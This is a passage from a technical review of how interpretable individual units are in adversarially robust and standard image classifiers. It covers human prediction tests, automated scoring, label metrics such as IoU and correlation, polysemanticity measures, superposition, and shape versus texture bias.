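People can score above 50% without learning anything about what activates a unit. If the nine weakest examples all show ears of corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, they can simply choose the other photograph. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry little information about the unit.

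| Model | Original score (%) | Score with uninformative examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83 | 60.0 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 80 | 53.6 |

The ResNet-50 has the higher score, but the transformer gains more over its own baseline, 26 points compared with 23. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses when the baselines are subtracted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) supports this kind of correction, since it defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

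Another reasonable correction is to divide each model's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible. The ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points and the transformer 46.4, so they achieved 57.5% and 56.9% of the possible gain, which are nearly equal. Knowing what fails to activate a unit is also arguably part of understanding it. Either way, a difference of a few points between models is hard to interpret without a baseline for each, and no one has measured one for the robust ResNet-50. A baseline effect seems unlikely to explain all of that model's large advantage with generated images, but this needs checking.

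### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing nine models cost about 12,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test using DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph, they calculate its average similarity to the strong examples minus its average similarity to the weak ones. If this difference is $\Delta_+$ for the photograph that activates the unit more and $\Delta_-$ for the other, the estimated chance of a correct answer is

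$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply $p$ responds to the similarities. The paper gives it as 0.16, which can't be right if the similarities are multiplied by $\alpha$, as the formula is written. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ is at most 4 and $p$ could never exceed about 0.65, but the researchers report averages of 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 instead gives sensible values. For example, if the first photograph has similarities of 0.55 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the second has 0.30 and 0.40, then $\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35$ and $p$ is about 0.90. Anyone reimplementing the score should check the published code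 to see whether it divides by 0.16.

Across units, the score's correlation with the human results was 0.80, close to the 0.82 that the researchers estimated as the maximum possible given the noise in 30 responses per unit. They also used the score to predict how well people would do on untested units. For GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 participants to test the predictions. As predicted, people did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

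The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, using photographs as the examples. The models' averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. In their chart ranking the models by score, the robust ResNet-50 appears somewhat below the standard one. This is a little surprising, because more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5) and robust training reduces accuracy. The gap can't be large because the whole range is so narrow, but the result doesn't support the idea that robust units have more coherent top-activating photographs.

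A high score may also mean only that a unit responds to something simple. When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training, its units scored above chance before training began, apparently because many responded to colour. Their average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the model's accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that units first learn simple features such as colours and shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replace them with more complex ones.

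### Newer tests on transformers

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a second photograph. In one, participants see examples of a feature and click where they expect it in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers tested directions found by sparse autoencoders, but not single units. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

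The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people on six transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicking scores were 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. A smaller transformer trained on labels scored 80.3. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although those had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. This is another reason not to use confidence as evidence that a description is correct.

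None of the six was adversarially trained. Published prediction tests on adversarially trained transformers or CLIP models are hard to find and may not exist. The evidence that robust training helps people predict units' responses therefore comes mainly from one ResNet-50.

### Choosing a score for a written description

Researchers can test a unit's name by comparing the photographs that contain the named thing with the photographs that activate the unit. Several formulas turn this comparison into a score, but some can score a bad name as highly as a correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the first three, so the correct name is "pet".

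Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the name. "Animal" has a recall of 1, although it is too broad. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the unit. "Dog" has a precision of 1, although it leaves out the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. The IoU is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet".

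The researchers turned this into two sanity checks. Both start from a unit's correct labels, which mark every image containing the thing the description names. The missing-labels test removes about half of them at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random images until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The researchers tested 18 scoring methods in eight settings, which covered both vision and language models. The datasets included ImageNet and photographs of birds.

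The table shows the percentage of units for which each score fell noticeably. The last column shows how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with known meanings. A value of 1 is perfect.

| Score | Missing labels (%) | Extra labels (%) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |
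| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |

IoU and ordinary correlation pass both tests. The "top and random" version of correlation uses 25 images from the top 0.2% by activation and 25 random ones. It fails because the large share of highly activating images makes it behave like recall. Asking people whether a name fits the top-activating images measures only recall, so even unanimous agreement can't show that the name is narrow enough. The 95% agreement in *Salient ImageNet* has the same limitation.

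The prediction test corresponds roughly to AUC, the chance that a description ranks a random activating image above a random non-activating one. AUC fails the extra-labels test. Suppose a unit is active on one image in 1,000, and a description fits all of those images plus an equal number of others. Its precision is only 50%, but a random inactive image fits it in only about one in 1,000 trials, and even then a guess between the two images is right half the time. Someone using the description would therefore pick the activating image in 99.95% of trials. The prediction test is good at detecting a description that misses much of what a unit responds to, but it can't detect one that is too broad.

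Testing a name on pictures from an image generator has the opposite weakness. If a unit is active on 90 of 100 generated pictures of water, the name "water" has high precision. But the test doesn't reveal what else activates the unit, so the name would pass even if the unit also responded to piano keyboards.

### Measuring whether a unit has several meanings

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for polysemantic units. For each unit, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most and use CLIP to represent each patch's content as a list of numbers. They sort the patches into two to five groups and measure how well separated the groups are, how closely they match the image classes, and how clearly a single phrase fits each group.

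The polysemanticity index is the product of the three measurements, after each is compared with chance and converted to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. A unit at chance on all three measurements has an index of $0.5^3 = 0.125$, and only a unit that does well on all of them can come close to 1.

The researchers tested a standard ResNet-50 on small photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Units in the last stage scored higher than those in the stage before. For one unit, channel 1680, 54% of the patches showed column-like structures and 46% showed foliage, while channel 1721 responded consistently to dogs' faces.

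The index is best treated as experimental, for several reasons. To estimate how well separated the groups would be by chance, the researchers rotate all the patches' numbers together. A rotation preserves every distance between patches, so the groups stay equally well separated. This measurement should therefore show no difference between real and random structure, yet the paper reports perfect discrimination for it. For the whole index in the last stage, the paper reports a discrimination of 0.599 in the text but 0.987 in the table, where 0.5 would be chance. The ranking of units is also unstable. When 40 patches were used instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original.

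A simple fix for the first problem is to compare the unit's patches with 50 patches drawn at random from the top patches of many different units. The index also excludes moderately activating patches, so those need to be examined separately.

### Swapping patches

Grouping the patches shows that they look different, but not that each group's content activates the unit. To test this, Gupta and Kumar chose ten units with high scores and replaced the patch that activated each unit most in a photograph. They compared five changes:

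- a patch from the same group, in the same place
- a patch from the unit's other group
- a patch that activates an unrelated unit
- a patch from the same group, in a different place
- an alteration elsewhere in the photograph

The first change raised activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range. A patch from the other group or from an unrelated unit lowered it. Putting the right patch in a different place had almost no effect on activation at the original position. The differences between the first change and the controls were statistically significant, so the content of the patch affects the unit.

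The second result fits poorly with the claim that these units have two meanings. If a unit responds to both columns and foliage, replacing a column with foliage should keep the unit active. The unit may also use the surroundings, and foliage doesn't suit a photograph of a building. Or the two groups may differ in how strongly they activate the unit. The case for two meanings would be much stronger if patches from both groups activated the unit when pasted onto the same plain backgrounds, and patches from unrelated units didn't.

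Anyone repeating the experiment also has to choose a patch size. The researchers define a patch as the whole area of the image that a unit can depend on, but for the last stage of a ResNet-50 that area is wider than the photograph. A patch of 64 or 96 pixels is a practical alternative, and trying both sizes shows whether the result depends on the choice. The method would not need to change for a robust ResNet-50.

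### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Two features that activate the same unit may reach it through different units in the layer below. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide a unit into subunits. For each strong activation, it multiplies every input by its weight to get that input's contribution. It then groups the activations by their patterns of contributions and creates one subunit for each group. Inputs that matter mainly to one group go to that group's subunit, and the subunits share the rest equally.

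Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 1, 1 and 0.5. A dog produces inputs of 3, 0 and 1, and a violin produces 0, 3 and 1. The first input goes to a dog subunit, the second to a violin subunit, and each gets half of the third weight:

| Photograph | Original unit | Dog subunit | Violin subunit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Violin | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

The two subunits always add up to the original activation, so the network's predictions don't change. Sparse autoencoders only approximate the original activations and can therefore reduce accuracy.

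The researchers' main test used DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. They chose one concept for each unit or subunit and measured how well it predicted activations on new images, over the whole range of activation. The average correlation was 0.10 for the original units and 0.34 for the subunits. This is a large improvement, but one concept still leaves most of a typical subunit's behaviour unexplained. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.3%, while the comparison autoencoders reached between 77.6% and 84.3%.

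These results come from a transformer without adversarial training, so it isn't known whether robust units would need less splitting. The method works on linear layers and on convolutions that process one position at a time, including the last convolution in each block of a ResNet-50. But a ResNet-50 block adds its input to that convolution's output, so splitting the convolution divides only part of the final unit. Analysing the whole unit would also require including the contribution from the block's input.

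### Scoring one label

Suppose the top-activating images of a robust unit suggest the label "water". Testing this label requires new images, say 10,000 photographs chosen without regard to the unit. It also requires deciding beforehand what counts as active, for example any activation above 1.0. The people who check the photographs for water shouldn't see the activations.

Imagine that the unit is active on 200 photographs and that 300 contain water. Of these, 120 are hits, with water in the picture and the unit active. Another 180 are false alarms, where the label wrongly predicts a response. The remaining 80 activations are misses, because the photographs contain no water. Then

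$$\text{precision} = \frac{120}{300} = 40\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{120}{120+180+80} \approx 0.32.$$

Accuracy would be misleading here. The label correctly predicts whether the unit is active for 97.4% of the photographs, but predicting that the unit is never active would be correct for 98%. A prediction test could also mislead. If people were shown one random active photograph and one random inactive one, a person who relied on the label and guessed when it didn't help would identify the active one about 79% of the time, even though the label is wrong about most photographs of water.

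Sorting the photographs by activation shows where the label stops working:

| Rank by activation | Photographs | With water | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | 19 | 95 |
| 21–200 | 180 | 101 | 56 |
| 201–1,000 | 800 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 80 | 0.9 |

Someone who looked only at the first 20 would have considered the label nearly perfect.

Examining the errors can help improve the explanation. Suppose 150 of the 180 false alarms show smooth water, while all 120 hits show ripples. Narrowing the label to "rippled water" would keep every hit and leave 30 false alarms. If 60 of the 80 misses show piano keyboards, and the unit is inactive on another 15 photographs of keyboards, adding keyboards to the label would add 60 hits and 15 false alarms.

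| Label | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 120 | 180 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0.32 |
| Rippled water | 120 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0.52 |
| Rippled water or piano keyboards | 180 | 45 | 20 | 80 | 90 | 0.73 |

The scores in the last two rows are too high because the new labels were based on the same photographs used to score them. The revised label needs to be tested on a different set of photographs before anyone relies on its score.

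These scores also depend on the threshold of 1.0. Correlation avoids this by using the activations themselves. If the average activation is 0.9 with water and 0.1 without it, and the standard deviation over all photographs is 0.3, the correlation for "water" is

$$r = \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{0.3}\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 0.45,$$

where 0.03 is the share of photographs with water. Squaring it shows that the label accounts for about 21% of the variation in the unit's activation.

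To avoid checking all 10,000 photographs by hand for one unit, a researcher can check all 200 active photographs and a random 500 of the 9,800 inactive ones. If 9 of the 500 contain water, the estimated number of false alarms is $9 \times 9{,}800/500 \approx 176$. With only nine examples, that estimate could easily be off by a third, so a close comparison between two labels needs a larger sample. Without the multiplication by 9,800/500, the score would count only 9 false alarms against 120 hits, and "water" would appear to have a precision of 93%.

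## How units differ between robust and standard models

A label that predicts a robust unit's activations well describes only that unit in that network. How well it applies to a standard network depends on how adversarial training changes the features. Most explanations should apply to both kinds of network if training only removes noise from features they share, but many won't if it makes the network learn different features.

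### Counting units by concept

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) labelled thousands of units in standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The robust versions were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 3, as in *Salient ImageNet*. To label the units, they used Network Dissection, which compares each unit's activations with photographs in which people have outlined about 1,400 concepts (objects, parts, scenes, textures, colours and materials).

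The program marks the area of each photograph where the unit's activation map is high. It then gives every concept an IoU score, which is the overlap between the marked area and the area outlined for that concept, divided by the area that either covers. This time, the score counts pixels over all the photographs instead of whole pictures. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU.

The table gives the change in the number of units with each kind of label, from the standard network to the robust one.

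| Network | Colour | Texture | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | +117% | +7% | −28% |
| GoogLeNet | +102% | +34% | −20% |

GoogLeNet also had 26% fewer units for parts of objects, and ResNet-50 changed in the same direction. The net shift toward lower-level labels was roughly 10 to 15% of the units in the tested layers. These figures only compare totals. The networks were trained separately, so unit 500 in one has no particular relation to unit 500 in the other, and the counts can't show that a particular dog detector became a colour detector.

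The object units that remained tended to respond to simpler objects. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people than the standard one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Each of its units also matched fewer concepts, 22.4 on average compared with 26.1. This is weak evidence that robust units are less polysemantic, because any concept with an IoU of 0.01 or more counted as a match, and related concepts such as "striped" and "banded" can both match one unit.

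The labels can be poor. For one unit in the standard AlexNet, the best-fitting concept was "spiralled", with an IoU of 0.057. Its top images included car wheels and clocks. Labels this loose may be good enough to show a trend across thousands of units, but they are a bad basis for explaining an individual unit.

### Shape and texture

Robust networks rely more on shape than standard networks do, even though they have more texture units and fewer object units. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,200 images that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat filled in with elephant skin. When the standard ResNet-50 assigned an image to one of the two categories, the category matched the shape 22% of the time, compared with 70% for the robust ResNet-50. These figures exclude images that a network assigned to neither category, which made up 27% to 44% of the images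 across the six networks.

Zhang and Zhu had found the same preference in ResNet-18s trained on smaller datasets. They altered test photographs in three ways. Style transfer replaced the textures but kept the outlines, and shuffling square patches did roughly the opposite. Saturation pushed each pixel value $v$ towards 0 or 1, which removes texture and sharpens edges:

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

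Robust networks lost less accuracy than standard ones as the saturation level $p$ of the test images increased. Saturation pushes pixel values toward 0 or 1. At $p=2$ the image is unchanged, while a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at $p=8$ and 0.998 at $p=1024$.

As a control, the style-transfer results include a standard network that fits its training data poorly, so its accuracy is close to that of some of the robust networks. The "restyled" columns count only photographs that the network recognised before they were restyled.

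| Network | Caltech-256 (%) | Restyled (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) | Restyled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 16.8 | 72.0 | 7.3 |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0 | 9.8 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Robust, weakest $\ell_\infty$ attack | 79.1 | 22.1 | 69.4 | 18.3 |
| Robust, strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack | 66.4 | 19.8 | 54.4 | 18.8 |

The underfitted network does no better than the standard one on restyled images, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the robust networks' advantage. Most of the change also appears when networks are trained against the weakest attack. A network trained at a small radius therefore may not use features much closer to a standard network's than one trained at a larger radius does, even if its accuracy is closer.

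On full-sized ImageNet, Chen and colleagues started with photographs that both the standard and the robust ResNet-50 classified correctly. After patch-shuffling, the robust network recognised 34% and the standard one 58%. The robust network did better on silhouettes (22% against 4%) and black-and-white tracings (54% against 17%). It also did better on restyled images, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on these than its standard counterpart (12.5% against 13.7%). The paper's text nevertheless claims an advantage for all three robust networks.

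The robust AlexNet has more texture units than the standard one, yet it depends more on shape. Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted how many shape-based and texture-based answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off units with texture labels affected nearly twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, it affected both about equally. Many of the robust network's extra texture units have labels such as "striped" and "banded", and a detector of parallel edges can presumably help to trace an outline. A Network Dissection label roughly describes what activates a unit, and the network may use the unit for something else.

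The same shift occurs in networks trained without attacks. A ResNet-50 trained only on restyled ImageNet photographs classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, and it had more texture units and fewer object units than a standard ResNet-50. After further training on ordinary photographs, it classified by texture 80% of the time and regained many of the object units. A plausible explanation is that many "dog" units in standard networks actually detect fur, and training produces fewer of these detectors when fur is an unreliable clue.

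### Object detectors that respond without the object

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, had already questioned whether standard networks contain object detectors. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, they made ten altered versions, each meant to make AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 choose a different wrong class. They then compared the original photographs that most activated each unit with the altered images that most activated it.

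Unit 147 in a late layer of VGG-16 seemed to detect birds' heads. In adversarially altered images, however, it responded to all sorts of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. It didn't respond to real birds that the attack had made the network misclassify. Dong and colleagues found that this pattern held generally for units whose most strongly activating photographs came from a few related classes. They concluded that such units respond to patches that help to predict a class, whether or not the object is there.

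This result is partly unavoidable, because an attack can't change a network's answer without changing the activations of some of the late units that lead to it. For example, any image that a ResNet-50 confidently classifies as a bird must activate penultimate units that raise the score for birds. The result still matters for naming units, because a label such as "bird's head" may predict a unit's activation well on ordinary photographs but fail completely on altered ones.

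To make units respond to the object itself, Dong and colleagues retrained the three networks with the loss

$$\alpha\,\ell(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x^*) + \beta\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|_2^2,$$

where $x^*$ is an altered copy of the photograph $x$, $\ell$ is the classification loss with the correct label, and $\phi$ is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer. The last term penalises any difference between the activations on the two versions. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

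After retraining, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.2%, and VGG-16's from 68.2% to 62.8%. The altered images that most activated a retrained unit mostly showed the same things as its top photographs. But Dong and colleagues tested the retrained units on the old altered images, which they had designed to fool the original networks. A fresh attack might well have activated the bird unit again, since a one-step attack that moved each pixel value by 5 out of 255 reduced the retrained ResNet-18 to 3.6% accuracy. The results also don't separate the effect of the extra term from that of ordinary adversarial training.

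### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis would explain why robust units are easier to interpret and why standard networks are easy to attack. In superposition, a layer with $n$ units represents more than $n$ features. This is possible if each feature is a direction across several units and only a few features are present at a time. Each unit then helps represent several features, which makes it polysemantic. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so the presence of one feature slightly changes the layer's estimate of others.

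On ordinary images these errors are small, but an attacker can make them add up. Take a simplified model in which the attacker changes the strength of each feature directly, with a total $\ell_2$ length of $r$. If the target feature overlaps with the others by $o_1, o_2, \dots$ (the cosines of the angles between them), the attacker can raise the layer's estimate of it by at most

$$r\sqrt{1 + \sum_i o_i^2}.$$

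If features don't overlap, a perturbation of $L_2$ norm $r$ to the feature values can change a feature's linear readout by at most $r$. If 800 other features each overlap with it by 0.1, the maximum is $3r$. If attacks work by exploiting this overlap, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

The prediction holds up well in small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension, though the researchers were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and in the one pair of networks they compared in detail,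 the robust network had about half the average overlap of the standard one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) removed the overlap in a small classifier, and all 1,000 attempted attacks then failed.

For real networks the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks with $\ell_2$ training radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. At any given sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks stored fewer overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but activations that vary in fewer directions should also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. The paper also describes the networks as ResNet-18s, but the layer sizes it gives, from 256 to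 2,048 channels, are those of a ResNet-50, so it is unclear which they used.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern. They also train a sparse autoencoder, then calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and count the "effective" features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

The number of effective features, $F$, is 4 when four features have equal shares, but about 2.6 when the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing $F$ by the number of units measures superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must overlap. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training sometimes increased $F$ while making the network more robust. This tended to happen when the task was simple and the network was large. With harder tasks or smaller networks, $F$ fell.

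That contradicts the claim that robust training always reduces superposition, but not Gorton and Lewis's result on ImageNet, which is a hard task. $F$ can also increase without any overlap as long as it stays below the number of units. Reduced superposition is therefore still a reasonable explanation for why robust ImageNet units are readable, though nobody has yet reduced superposition directly in a large network to see whether the network becomes harder to attack.

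*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop features that small input changes can easily manipulate, which leaves fewer to store. If this is right, robust networks lack some of the features in standard ones and are not just clearer versions of them. The dropped features overlapped more with others than the retained ones did. The retained features tended to form opposite pairs along a single direction. These pairs interfere very little, because when one feature is present, it pushes the estimate of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets that estimate to zero.

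### Whether robust networks share people's categories

Shape preferences and readable gradients suggest that robust networks see more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images on which two robust networks confidently disagree. An image generator produced candidates, and a search algorithm adjusted the generator's inputs to minimise

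$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x),$$

where $f_1(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the first network gives to class $A$ and $f_2(B\mid x)$ the probability that the second gives to class $B$. The networks were a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L and two transformers, all trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 4/255. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two classes, and ten people judged each image.

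On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched those same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

These scores show that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the others. They don't measure how well the networks match people overall, because on every image one network chose $A$ and the other chose $B$. Exactly one of them therefore matched the person's choice, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. A single network could still have scored far above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared a given network's judgements, that network scored about 86%.

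Reznik and colleagues' test of 17 other robust networks is more informative, because those networks played no part in making the images. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better were not significantly closer to people. The study included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training increases agreement with people. It does cite earlier work on small images, in which people tended to side with a robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. Robust training may therefore bring networks closer to people but still leave a large gap.

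Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the gap in another way. For each class, they considered all the images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability was high enough, then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, the estimate is

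$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

which is 10 for ten equal variances and about 1.2 when one direction has nine times the variance of the only other.

| Images (CIFAR-10, 3,072 pixel values) | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| Accepted by a standard network | 3,060 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | 10 |

Across 18 networks, class dimensions tended to be lower in the more robust networks, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Most samples looked like noise, but in the most robust network for which the paper shows examples, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable. These classes had dimensions of only 80 to 140.

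The trend is convincing, but the size of the gap depends on the method. In a standard network, the gradient steps reach the threshold after a very short distance, so the samples are still mostly the noise they started from, which varies in nearly every direction. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people would still recognise a horse with faint static added in any direction, so they accept a much larger set of images as horses than just photographs of horses. Still, a robust network clearly classifies many images as horses that no one would call horses, and some of its units must be active on them. Labels that describe those units well on photographs may not apply to these images.

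### Reliance on spurious features

Robust networks may also rely more on an object's surroundings. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that in linear regression with separate core and spurious features, training against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks increased reliance on the spurious features. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did so only when the spurious features were larger in scale than the core ones.

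A small linear example shows why adversarial training can make a model rely on spurious features. Suppose the core feature equals the target exactly and the spurious feature equals it apart from a little noise. Ordinary training gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. An $\ell_2$ attack of radius $\epsilon$ can then move the prediction by $\epsilon$. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it can move the prediction by only $0.71\epsilon$, so adversarial training favors splitting the weight. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can move the prediction by $\epsilon$ in both cases, so splitting the weight has no benefit. But if the spurious feature is twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on that feature alone is enough to predict the target almost exactly, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack can move the prediction by only $0.5\epsilon$.

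The small drop in relative core sensitivity among robust ResNets is consistent with the result for linear models, although deep networks are not linear. An $\ell_2$-trained network may therefore be useful for finding spurious features but unreliable for estimating how much a standard network depends on them.

### Carrying an explanation over to a standard model

If a unit in a robust ResNet-50 responds to water and contributes to the class "drake", it is safe to conclude that water appears with drakes in the training photographs often enough for a network to use it. A standard network trained on the same photographs could have learned the same association, so water is worth testing. The noise tests and the photographs of empty bird feeders described earlier are tests of this kind.

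A researcher has to look for a water unit in the standard network before claiming that it has one. They can do this by running both networks on a few thousand new photographs and correlating the activations of the robust network's water unit with those of each of the 2,048 standard units. They then need to check the best match on a second set of photographs, because with 1,000 photographs the best of 2,048 unrelated units would reach a correlation of about 0.1 by chance. A more serious problem is that water units and boat units will also correlate. Photographs of water without boats and of boats on land can distinguish them. If no single unit matches, a weighted mixture of units might, in which case the explanation applies to a direction in the standard network rather than a unit.

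Even units that match well may detect different features. A robust "wheel" unit may respond to a round outline and a standard one to spokes and tread, and both will be active on photographs of cars. Zhang and Zhu's alterations can help reveal the difference if one measures the unit's activation instead of the network's accuracy. Shuffling patches within the wheel should lower the robust unit's activation more, and reducing the wheel to a silhouette should lower the standard unit's more. Explanations that mention only a colour or a simple pattern, such as stripes, are probably less prone to this problem, but they need the same check.

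Of the findings from a robust network, the absence of a feature is the least likely to hold for a standard one. A standard network may have dozens of units for fur even if a search of the robust network finds none, because adversarial training appears to remove this kind of unit.
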